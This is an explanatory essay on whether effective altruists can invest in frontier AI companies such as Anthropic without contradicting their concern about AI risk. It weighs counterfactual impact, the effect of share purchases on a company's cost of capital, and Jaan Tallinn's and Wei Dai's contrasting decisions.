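# Whether investing in companies that may build dangerous AI is compatible with effective altruism's priorities

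## What is being asked, and why does it divide effective altruists?

Effective altruism is a movement and research project whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them rank the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe, or even human extinction, among the world's most pressing problems. Yet some members have invested in frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models, and others have become rich working for them. The question is whether someone can do that and still act on the priorities they profess.

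Much of the argument is about Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, and that many also came from effective altruism. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI in a filing with 93 pages of risk factors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

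Those shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, making Anthropic the first company devoted to frontier AI to list. The listing means more people have to answer the question. Until then, Anthropic's owners were mostly staff, technology companies, venture funds and a few wealthy individuals. Now anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares, and many people with a pension will own a little of the company without having decided to.

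### How effective altruists set priorities

Effective altruists usually compare actions by expected value, adding up the possible results weighted by their probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million people counts as a thousand lives, so it ranks above saving 500 people for certain. This reasoning favours long shots with very large stakes. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation at the centre of the movement, accepts this and works on problems where it is unsure that effort achieves much. It acknowledges that other people prefer causes where they can be more confident of doing some good.

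Effective altruists choose between causes by asking how important a problem is (how much good solving it would do), how neglected it is (how little effort others already devote to it) and how tractable it is (how much progress extra effort would bring). The three criteria are roughly multiplied together, so an enormous problem that nobody can do anything about scores close to zero. 80,000 Hours scored causes this way in 2016, on a scale where two extra points meant a cause was ten times as promising. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80 000 hours focus area recommendations* reports that risks from AI scored over six points higher than health in developing countries, implying they were more than a thousand times as promising. The figure depended on 80,000 Hours' baseline assumptions, which readers could vary in an online quiz, so it is better read as a statement of those assumptions than as a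 measurement.

The effective altruism movement began with causes other than AI. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* describes how its own staff's priorities developed. In 2009, the scale of global poverty struck them. Health services in rich countries will spend over $1 million to save a life, while the charity evaluator GiveWell has found charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000. The staff then looked at factory farming, which kills around a trillion animals a year and which philanthropists spend only about $400 million a year trying to end. Next, they considered future generations. If humanity lasts another 100 million years with one generation a century, there will be a million more generations, and extinction would prevent all of them from living. By this reasoning, a war that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99% of people,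 even though the two differ by only about 1% in their effect on people now alive.

AI fitted the criteria unusually well. It might cause human extinction, and 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on the risks, perhaps 1,000 of them on the technical problem of keeping AI systems aligned with human aims and under human control. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI among its top problems since 2016.

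Many effective altruists do not share 80,000 Hours' view that AI is the top priority. Members divide fairly evenly between AI and global poverty as the leading cause, with animal welfare not far behind, and those most involved in the movement lean more towards AI. Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as how soon AI will match people at most intellectual work, and the rest is about values. 80,000 Hours says that without its views on AI's importance, extreme risks, future people and uncertain bets, it would rank factory farming and global health higher, and that if animals did not count either, global health might come first. Even someone who cares only about people alive now could plausibly put AI first if they expect transformative AI by 2030.

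These differences affect how effective altruists view investing in AI companies. Someone who puts poverty first may see AI shares mainly as a source of money. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings helped inspire the movement, called the new AI wealth a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to act on extreme poverty, in an Associated Press report that KSL carried. Someone who puts AI risk first has to consider what the investment helped to build.

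A simple calculation shows how much the two can differ. Suppose, for illustration, that an investment raises the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 8 lives. At $3,000 per life saved, the investor could match that by donating $24,000 to global health, assuming that saving some lives can make up for putting others at risk, which many people would deny. If we also count the million future generations, each as large as today's, the expected loss becomes 8 million lives and the matching donation $24 billion, if health charities could even spend that much at $3,000 a life. Nobody knows the true probability, and an investment that made a company more careful might lower the risk. But even people who agree on all the facts about an investment can disagree about whether to make it, because they differ on whether to count future generations.

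Both sides would want to know the investment's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a charity that would have raised the same sum from somebody else. The charity is no better off, and the donor's real effect is whatever that other person now does with the million. Effective altruists who own AI shares often reason the same way about a company with plenty of other willing investors.

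They also have a long-standing reason to think well of lucrative work. Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income, and 80,000 Hours suggests it to people who do not want to work directly on a pressing problem. It has adherents at Anthropic. More than 60 current and former employees have pledged at least 10% of their income to charity, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish article that draws on the Financial Times. Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known example of earning to give, built the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and promised to donate his fortune, but is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud.

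### What counts as support

"Investing in AI" covers acts that differ a good deal in what the company receives and what the supporter gets back, though people often talk about them as if they were one.

A grant provides money without buying shares. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grantmaker, made a grant to OpenAI in 2017. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

In a primary purchase, the investor buys newly issued shares, and the company gets the cash to spend on chips and staff. Young companies sell these shares to a small number of backers in private rounds. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who set up and funds Coefficient Giving with his wife, Cari Tuna, invested in Anthropic's first round in 2021. Bankman-Fried's FTX later paid $500 million for non-voting shares in Anthropic.

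A company can also issue new shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November. In that offering, the company sold 956 million shares at $83 each and its seven founders sold about 23 million of their own, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). So about $79 billion went to Anthropic and about $2 billion to the founders. A separate private placement, with buyers such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, added $26 billion.

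Buying existing shares from another holder is a secondary purchase, and the company receives nothing directly. When trading in Anthropic opened on 19 November, the first price was $111.50. Someone who bought at that price paid $28.50 a share more than a buyer in the offering, and all the money went to the seller. Most effective altruists who pick AI shares for their own savings make secondary purchases, usually of shares in big technology companies. The poster who started the forum thread *Ethical AI investments?* had held Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta.

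Index funds, which hold every company in a market index in set proportions, are probably the most common link between effective altruists and AI companies, because so many keep their savings in these funds without making any judgement about AI. The analytics firm Intropic expects index funds to buy up to 30% of Anthropic's offered shares by the end of 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). That would be as many as 294 million shares.

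Employees also support AI companies through their labour, and they take much of their pay as equity (part-ownership of the company). An engineer who accepts shares in place of salary supplies skilled work and saves the employer cash. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in equity just after its stock market debut, an average of nearly $44 million each. The most prominent effective altruist among them is Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who joined in January 2025.

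People dispute how many of Karnofsky's colleagues belong to the movement. His wife, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, told Wired that she does not identify with the term, and the early employee Amanda Askell said that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". The forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* contrasts those remarks with the company's many personal ties to the movement. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile outside account, goes further and describes some of the newly rich staff as effective altruists "hiding in plain sight".

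### The main positions

Greg Colbourn, who founded the EA Hotel (now called CEEALAR), a residence for people working on the movement's projects, holds that nobody should invest in companies that may build dangerous AI. He wants a global moratorium on artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. He urges owners of Anthropic shares to sell them and employees to resign with a public statement. He no longer considers himself an effective altruist because he thinks the movement's money and influence are on Anthropic's side. To those who plan to get rich and give, he replies that there is little point in having millions to donate if the way they made the money soon kills everyone. That argument is strong if catastrophe is both near and likely, but weaker if donations have a decade or two to work.

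People can also refuse to invest for reasons unrelated to the effects of investing. The poster in *Ethical AI investments?* sold after watching an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger of AI, but did not expect the sale to change AI's course. The poster simply did not want to "invest in the end of humanity", and arguments about counterfactual impact do not address that motive.

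Others would invest and donate the returns. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another investor in Anthropic's first round, says he does roughly this, giving the proceeds to AI safety. This is earning to give with investment returns instead of a salary, and it is justified only if the donations do more good than the investment does harm.

The choice of company mattered to Moskovitz. He and Tuna invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing", he told the New York Times, in a passage reproduced by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. On this view, an investment is worth making if it strengthens a more careful developer or gives the investor influence over the company. Moskovitz became a non-voting board observer. He now says that AI is moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, so it is unclear how much the investment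 achieved. In early 2025 the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally. His case therefore overlaps with Tallinn's, and few holders of AI shares rely on a single justification.

The most permissive of the common positions allows buying listed shares but not investing in private rounds. The argument is that a young company may need the money, while a very large one does not. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz took a version of this position in March 2023, when he advised against investing in any AI company that might be short of funds. He made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft because they had so much cash that their share prices barely affected what they could spend. His test is whether a company needs capital, and listed companies can need it too. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion while going public, and its chief executive,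 Dario Amodei, told CNBC on the day of the debut that he hopes to borrow as well.

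## Does an investor's money speed up AI, and would that be harmful?

### From a share purchase to a data centre

A primary purchase gives the company cash to spend. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic sold $65 billion of new shares to private investors. Anthropic (2026) expected the money to pay for more computing power and for research on safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Investors could not choose between those uses. With more computing power, a company can train larger models and run more experiments, so it may reach a given level of capability sooner. But extra money may not have this effect if chip factories are already working at capacity, because it then mostly drives up the price of chips.

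Buying shares from another shareholder affects the company only if the extra demand raises the share price. A higher price lowers the cost of capital, the return a company must offer investors to raise money. Each new share then brings in more cash for the same claim on future profits, so more projects are worth funding. The company can also hire and keep engineers with fewer shares, because each share is worth more.

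Suppose an investor buys $1 million of a company's listed shares, and the extra demand adds $1 million to the company's market value. If the company issues new shares equal to 2% of its stock that year, it will raise about $20,000 more. If it also pays staff in new shares equal to 1% of its stock, that pay will be worth about $10,000 more. Both gains depend on the higher price lasting until the company issues the shares. If the investor had instead put the $1 million into a private round or a share offering, the company would have received all of it, 50 times the $20,000.

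For some companies the effect could even be the opposite. Many mature companies buy back more shares than they issue, and a higher share price makes those buybacks more expensive. An investor who bids up the price therefore leaves such a company with slightly less cash, though its staff's equity is still worth more.

### The offering and the day after

Anthropic's stock market debut let investors make either type of purchase within about a day. When the offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had raised about $93.5 billion before fees, from 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The company received about $91.6 billion of this, plus $26 billion from the private placement, for a total of about $117.6 billion.

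Press figures differ because they count different things. The $107.3 billion reported by Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* includes the founders' sales and the private placement, but not the 147 million extra shares that the banks running the offering bought under an option. Not all of the money was new, because Google's $10 billion share of the placement partly fulfilled an earlier commitment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic expects 104.8 billion net of two operations*. The final prospectus listed computing capacity, infrastructure and hiring among the uses of the money, along with about $4.3 billion for taxes due on staff share awards.

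An investor who put $1 million into the offering got about 12,000 shares. Roughly $979,000 of that money went to Anthropic before fees, and the rest went to the founders. An investor who spent the same amount at the end of the first day's trading, when the price was $97.17, got about 10,300 shares, and Anthropic received none of the money.

Strong demand before trading began also let Anthropic raise about $17 billion more than the maximum under its original terms. The company first marketed 801.4 million new shares at $70 to $78, which would have brought in at most $62.5 billion. Orders then reached nearly seven times the number of shares available, and it sold 956.4 million at $83, for $79.4 billion.

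Buyers on the first day paid Anthropic nothing, but they probably also helped it raise more money by holding up the share price. Banks that run an offering usually sell more shares than they have been allotted. They buy the extra shares in the market if the price falls below the offer price, or from the company, under an option, if it rises. Anthropic's shares stayed well above the $83 offer price, so the banks bought all 147 million extra shares from the company, which brought it another $12.2 billion. No small investor made the difference, because the shares closed 17% above the offer price and the banks would have used their option without any one buyer.

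### How far buying and selling move prices

The worked example assumed that $1 of demand adds $1 to a company's market value. Finance researchers disagree about that figure, and much of their evidence comes from divestment, in which investors sell or refuse to hold shares for moral reasons.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculate how much divestment raises the cost of capital. When some investors sell, the price has to fall far enough to persuade others to hold more. The calculation uses three inputs. Socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth, they avoid about a quarter of companies, and the avoided companies' returns follow the rest of the market so closely that other investors need little inducement to swap one group for the other. The resulting rise in the cost of capital is 0.0044 percentage points, so a company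 that had to offer investors 8% would now have to offer 8.0044%.

Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that divestors would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also checked their theory against an index of socially responsible American companies, which the world's largest social index fund tracks. When companies joined or left the index, their share prices and cost of capital hardly changed.

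If a company loses 20% of its value for each percentage point added to its cost of capital, their result, a rise of 0.0044 points, would cut its value by about 0.09%. Divestors sold roughly 2% of the company to cause that fall, so each dollar of selling removed about 4 cents of market value. If buying works the same way, the $1 million purchase in the worked example would help the company raise about $900, not $20,000.

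Other research finds that demand moves prices much more. The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in 2021 that moving $1 into the stock market raises its total value by about $5. One reason is that many funds have rules about what they must hold, so they do not sell when prices rise. Estimates for single companies are usually lower, often close to dollar for dollar, because investors can switch to similar stocks. AI companies may be harder to replace in a portfolio than the broad group of companies that Berk and van Binsbergen studied, in which case demand would move their prices more.

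Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also analysed divestment and found a larger effect. His result need not contradict Berk and van Binsbergen, who ask whether today's divestors change what companies do. An individual investor should instead compare the effect of selling with its cost. If other shares are close substitutes, selling achieves little, but it also costs the investor very little in lost returns. So even a weak effect could justify selling, unless the investor has a reason to own AI shares in particular, such as hedging.

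Making capital more expensive could also backfire. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) found that heavy polluters polluted more when their financing became more expensive, while cheaper financing barely changed companies that were already clean. In an earlier version of the paper, Hartzmark and Shue (2023) noted that a 1% change in a heavy polluter's emissions outweighs a 100% change at a typical clean company.

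An AI company that ran short of money might likewise cut safety research before the work that brings in revenue. But the comparison with polluters is imperfect, because a power station can keep polluting without new investment, whereas building a more capable model takes a great deal of new money. Expensive capital would therefore limit the dangerous activity as well as the spending that makes it safer. It would probably slow an AI company down overall, though the company might be less careful at each stage.

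### Which AI companies could run short of money?

In 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a rule against investing in AI companies that might be short of funds. His reasoning holds up well, but his list of cash-rich exceptions is out of date. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Google, one of those exceptions, was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. A company that goes to investors for that much money now cares about the terms they offer, even if it could pay for a smaller expansion itself.

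Anthropic is a harder case because it had plenty of cash before it went public. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, having raised $141.1 billion since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Its operations generated a net $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

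Anthropic had also committed to spending more than $70 billion on computing over 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The cash it held in June, plus the proceeds of the offering and the placement, would cover only a little over half of the larger figure. Growing sales may cover the rest, since revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. But Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more computing power than it has ordered. The company did not need investors' money to survive, but it may well need the money to grow as fast as it wants, which is what matters to anyone worried about the speed of AI.

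OpenAI looks more dependent on investors than Anthropic does. Its losses deepened while Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter. In October, OpenAI was hurrying to secure investor commitments before Anthropic's listing, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). It raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as Nairametrics reports in *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Investing in a private OpenAI round is close to the clearest case of what Mowshowitz advised against.

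The answer can also change with the market. Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, describe investors growing uneasy in October about AI companies' debts and about whether data centres would ever pay for themselves. One more buyer hardly matters when investors are eager and a company can raise what it wants, but each buyer matters more when investors are nervous and the company may have to drop projects. An investor who follows Mowshowitz's reasoning would therefore have to check a company's plans and the state of the market before each purchase, because any list of safe companies would soon be out of date.

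### Is faster AI more dangerous?

The main argument against speeding up AI is that doing so leaves less time to make AI safe. Researchers need time to work out how to control more capable systems, and governments need time to write rules and learn to enforce them. AI companies acknowledge part of this problem. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI-assisted research could advance its models' capabilities faster than its safety measures, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*. Dario Amodei has called on AI developers to slow the release of new capabilities, although Saini and Wang note that Anthropic has since released another model to keep pace with OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited safety when he said in September the company would not go public in 2026. He called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable".

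A rough calculation shows how much harm a single investment might do. Anthropic's computing commitments for 12 months come to about $2,200 a second. If money translates directly into speed, $1 million brings its progress forward by about seven and a half minutes. The calculation also assumes that getting to advanced AI a year sooner raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, though nobody knows the real figure and some people think getting there sooner would lower the risk. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss of life from three $1 million investments would be as follows.

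| Investment of $1 million | Extra money for the company | Time by which progress speeds up | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary purchase | $1,000,000 | 7.5 minutes | About 1,140 |
| Secondary purchase, if $1 of demand adds $1 of value | $20,000 | 9 seconds | About 23 |
| Secondary purchase, if $1 of demand adds 4 cents of value | $900 | 0.4 seconds | About 1 |

These figures are near the top of the range for that level of risk. They assume that every dollar speeds up the work, that the whole industry advances in step with Anthropic, and that nobody else would have supplied the money. Even so, they show how a tiny effect on a company can still matter. At $3,000 per life saved, offsetting the expected deaths from the primary purchase would take about $3.4 million in donations to global health, more than three times the sum invested. Offsetting those from a secondary purchase would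 take about $69,000 or $3,000, depending on how much demand moves prices. If a year's acceleration added only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, these donations would be ten times smaller.

Some people argue that slowing AI development could make AI more dangerous. If developers hold off on training larger models while chipmakers keep making more and better chips, unused computing power builds up. When developers resume, they can use all of it at once, and AI's capabilities may jump too quickly for anyone to find and fix problems. Altman made a version of this argument in 2023, favouring an earlier start and more gradual progress.

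The argument works better against a temporary ban on training large models than against withholding investment. Under a ban, companies could keep buying chips that they were not allowed to use fully. An investor who withholds money leaves them with less to spend on chips and gives chipmakers less reason to build factories. Investment in AI companies adds to the stock of computing power, so it is a poor way to prevent a surplus. Slower investment could still leave a surplus if chip technology improved for other reasons, but the surplus would probably be smaller.

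Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI start-up Mechanize, defends speeding up AI. He still considers himself an effective altruist because he supports the movement's use of evidence and its commitment to helping others impartially. He thinks the case for slowing down depends on many uncertain and questionable assumptions, yet parts of the movement treat it as a "sacred" value. After he helped found Mechanize, a campaigner for an AI pause called him a "sellout and traitor". Several members of the movement disagreed with him about AI but accepted that he was acting on its principles.

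The usual argument for acceleration, which Barnett shares, is that delay also leads to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths through better medicine and faster economic growth. If it could prevent a tenth of them, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. If only people alive now count, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.75 points. The table assumes a reduction of one percentage point for each year of delay, which is above both thresholds, but a sceptic could reasonably choose a figure below them.

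If a million future generations count too, the thresholds fall by a factor of about a million, and almost any reduction in the risk of extinction would justify a year's delay. A delay might reduce that risk if researchers used the year to learn to control AI systems and governments used it to prepare for them, but it might not if they made little progress and the most careful developers lost their lead. Someone who expects the latter can hold AI shares without believing that their money does harm, even if they care as much about extinction as anyone else in the movement.

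## Does it matter that someone else would have invested anyway?

The estimates of expected deaths from a $1 million investment assumed that nobody else would have supplied the money. But a company that loses one backer usually looks for another. If it finds one who will pay the same price, the first investor's decision changes who owns the shares but not the company's budget. Effective altruists call this replaceability, and apply the idea to jobs as well as capital. A fully replaceable investor can give away profits that would otherwise have gone to someone less worried about AI.

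Jaan Tallinn has invested on this basis for more than a decade and has defended it in public.

### Tallinn's plan

Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, became alarmed about AI after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, and the two met in 2009. His investment fund later invested in the second and third funding rounds of DeepMind, a London AI company, and ended up owning about 1% of it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $650 million. In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large round, which raised $124 million, as Pokk (2021) reported in *Jaan Tallinn vedas 124 miljoni dollari suurust investeerimisringi*. He invested again in 2022, and paid about $60 million across the two rounds.

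Jaan Tallinn said in 2023 that his aim was to "displace money that doesn't care", according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. Before committing to invest in Anthropic, he asked Dario Amodei to seek offers from venture capital firms, according to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*. He wanted to take another investor's place without giving the company extra money that would speed up AI. A rival offer is about the best evidence an investor can get that someone else would have invested, though Ámbito does not say whether any firm made one.

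By 2023 Tallinn thought the plan had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other AI companies he had funded did not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. (Anthropic said it never signs petitions.) He had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the start: he liked its focus on safety, but told Semafor that creating it was also "proliferation", since one more competitor might speed up the race. His disappointment was mostly about how little influence he had over what the companies did, even though he would now profit from them instead of an indifferent shareholder.

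He nevertheless kept investing, and in 2025 he answered critics on an internet forum. He said he was open to improving his policy of investing in AI and giving the proceeds to AI safety, but thought any better policy would have to account for some awkward facts. Prominent AI founders raise funds easily, so if he had declined, venture capital firms would probably have backed Anthropic from the beginning. His giving also rises and falls with his wealth. And the world needs his giving most if AI progresses quickly, which is when AI shares are likely to do well.

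### Weighing the donations against the capital

Tallinn's defence amounts to a calculation with four inputs:

Net effect = (extra returns donated × good per donated dollar) − (capital truly added × harm per dollar)

The extra returns are what the investment earns beyond an ordinary one, because the investor could have donated the ordinary return anyway. The added capital is the part of the investment that nobody else would have supplied.

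Suppose someone invests $10 million in an AI company, and others would otherwise have supplied 95% of that money. The investment then adds $0.5 million to the company's funds. If it earns $40 million more than an ordinary investment and the investor donates all of that, they donate $80 for every dollar they add to the company. The investment is harmful overall only if each added dollar does more than 80 times as much harm as a donated dollar does good. That threshold falls to 8 times if others would have supplied only half the money, and to 4 times if they would have supplied none.

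The earlier estimate for a primary purchase gives a rough idea of the true ratio of harm per dollar to good per dollar. Offsetting $1 million of added capital took about $3.4 million in donations to global health, so the ratio is about 3.4, below even the ratio of 4. An investor who expected a gain that large could justify the purchase without appealing to replaceability, provided that saving some people can make up for endangering others.

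Counting a million future generations multiplies the harm by about a million but leaves the health charities' benefits much the same. A donor who counts them would need to fund work that also protects future people, such as AI safety. The small size of that field helps Tallinn's case. In April 2026 he told the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu that the world was spending roughly $1 trillion a year on building AI and less than $1 billion on making it safe. Suppose a 1% rise in the first figure does as much harm as a 1% rise in the second does good. Then a dollar given to safety does at least 1,000 times as much good as a dollar invested in AI does harm, and the investor in the example does far more good than harm. But this assumes that safety spending works about as reliably as spending on AI itself.

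### Would others really have paid?

Anthropic's early history casts doubt on Tallinn's claim that founders like Amodei have no trouble raising money. Venture capital firms passed on the company for years because they feared that its unusual structure and fixation on safety made it a bad investment, according to Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table*. Individuals, some of them linked to effective altruism, dominated the early rounds. No venture firm led a round until Spark Capital did in 2023, when several others were more interested in OpenAI, as Singh notes in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*. The investment firm Iconiq, which led a $13 billion round in 2025, had earlier turned Anthropic down.

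Tallinn, by contrast, thinks Anthropic's founders could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a higher valuation. He points out that venture firms backed several other companies started by former OpenAI staff. He believes the founders did not want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy, so they may have preferred sympathetic individuals to venture firms. A critic who had argued that Anthropic would have struggled without Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz later came to think it could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

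It seems plausible that others would have supplied the money for the 2021 round, which was small for the industry and was raised by well-known founders. This is less plausible for the 2022 round. FTX supplied $500 million of the $580 million, and if venture firms were still staying away, Anthropic might have had to settle for much less or wait until 2023. For that round, it is more reasonable to assume that others would have supplied half the money than 95% of it.

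The 95% assumption may even be too low today. Shortly before Anthropic went public, investors needed at least $25 million to get in (Garfinkle, 2026, *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million*). Orders for the public offering came to nearly seven times the shares available.

But an investor who is easy to replace should not usually expect exceptional returns. If many others would pay the same price, that price probably reflects the company's prospects, so the expected return is close to that of other investments with similar risk. Exceptional returns tend to go to people who invest when most others will not, which is also when their money makes the most difference to the company. So an investor who claims both that others would have supplied the money and that the shares will fund unusually large donations has to explain what those others overlooked about the company's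 value.

Tallinn's results show how the two inputs moved together. His shares were worth $15.6 billion at the offer price, about 260 times what he paid, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. That puts the break-even ratio above 250 even if nobody else would have supplied any of the money. Someone who bought in the last private round, in May 2026, had gained only about 40% by the offering, and the shares dipped below the offer price on 24 November. If others would have supplied 99% of a $10 million investment in that round, the investment added $0.1 million in funding and gained $4 million, for a ratio of about 40.

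The 2021 decision should be judged by what Tallinn expected at the time, not by the 260-fold gain. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* cites people interviewed by CNBC who said he did not expect the investment to be profitable. A bet that will probably lose money can still have a high expected return if there is a small chance of an enormous gain. But if he expected no more than an ordinary return, he could not have counted extra donations as a benefit in 2021, and the case for investing had to rest on influence.

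The financial benefit of investing in a private round is only the extra money it makes over the next best investment, which may not be an "ordinary investment". An investor who wanted money for AI safety could have bought listed shares in chipmakers or large technology companies from other shareholders. If those shares did nearly as well, they would have funded nearly the same donations while adding far less capital to the industry.

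### Four ways the simple version can go wrong

The displaced investor still has money to invest. Venture firms used to pick one company in a field, but they now often back several rivals. Sequoia Capital already held stakes in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI when it planned to invest in Anthropic, according to Verdict's *Sequoia Capital plans billion-dollar investment in Claude-maker Anthropic*. A firm that loses its place in one AI company's round may buy more of another. In the example, other investors have $9.5 million free to invest elsewhere. If half of it goes to rival AI companies, the industry as a whole gains $5.25 million, and the ratio falls from 80 to under 8. The harm could be greater if the rivals are less careful.

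An early backer's reputation may also help a company in ways that a stranger's money would not. People who worry about AI may be more willing to join a start-up if Tallinn has invested in it. He accepts that pointing to sympathetic investors may have helped Anthropic make its first hires, though he is unsure. If an investor's name is worth another $2 million to the company, the investor's true contribution rises from $0.5 million to $2.5 million. One critic suggested that investors who think someone else would invest in their place should publish their concerns about a company before investing, so that engineers considering jobs there know what to watch for. This would weaken the endorsement without affecting the returns.

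Returns can also arrive too late for investors who need the money sooner. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, 2.6 times what FTX had paid. The shares would have been worth roughly $37 billion, or 74 times what FTX had paid, at the IPO price in November 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever*.

Tallinn has had the opposite problem, a fortune he cannot yet spend. ERR News' *Jaan Tallinn tops Äripäev rich list with €10.3bn net worth* (2026) reports that Äripäev, an Estonian business newspaper, attributed nearly €9.8 billion of his €10.3 billion fortune to Anthropic. Yet he has donated a little over $140 million to AI safety and related causes, less than 1% of what his Anthropic shares were worth at the offer price. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which accounts for about half of his giving,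 rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. When a critic asked why they were not larger, he blamed cryptocurrency prices and a shortage of cash. Anthropic's rules stop some large shareholders from selling for up to a year after the listing.

These delays weaken the third part of Tallinn's defence. He says his donations matter most if AI advances quickly, but if it advances very quickly, they may come too late to help. He concedes that his policy "does not work too well" in that case. The policy works best if AI advances quickly enough to make the shares valuable but slowly enough to leave a few years to spend the proceeds.

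Finally, the donations might do harm. Tallinn told Hsu that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that it is much easier to be confident of having an effect than to know whether the effect is good. Much of the AI safety community's technical research has also helped companies build more capable systems. If 60% of the donated money does good and the other 40% does as much harm per dollar, $40 million in donations achieves only as much as $8 million that was sure to help.

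The table shows how each of these problems changes the $10 million example. The break-even ratio is how many times greater the harm per dollar must be than the good per dollar to cancel the gain.

| Assumption | Capital truly added | Effective donations | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others would have supplied 95% | $0.5 million | $40 million | 80 |
| Others would have supplied 50% | $5 million | $40 million | 8 |
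| 95%, but half of the displaced money goes to rivals | $5.25 million | $40 million | 7.6 |
| 95%, but the investor's name is worth $2 million | $2.5 million | $40 million | 16 |
| 95%, but only a quarter of the gain arrives in time | $0.5 million | $10 million | 20 |
| 95%, but 40% of donations do harm | $0.5 million | $8 million | 16 |
| 95%, with all four problems | $7.25 million | $2 million | 0.28 |

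Any one of the four problems alone leaves a comfortable margin over the estimate of 3.4, but all four together eliminate it. The investment is then harmful unless an added dollar does less than about a third as much harm as a donated dollar does good. The inputs are invented, so neither the first row nor the last is a forecast. But the last row shows that a high rate of replacement cannot settle the matter by itself, because the result depends at least as much on where the displaced money goes and what the donations achieve.

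Each dollar invested might also reduce harm rather than add to it. Someone who thinks that a well-funded Anthropic makes the industry safer would count its added capital as a benefit, and so would have no reason to hope that another investor would have supplied the money anyway. Tallinn thinks Anthropic is far more careful than its competitors but doubts that anyone should be building such systems. He is not certain that his investment helped, but a world in which he had declined does not look "obviously better" to him.

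### Why Wei Dai said no

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency and for his ideas about decision theory, also declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of the company's plans and views on safety, or becoming personally involved in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about Anthropic. All of these concerns apply even if someone else would have invested the same money. Another investor could not have signalled Dai's approval, and his wish to stay out of an activity he considered harmful did not depend on whether his money made a difference.

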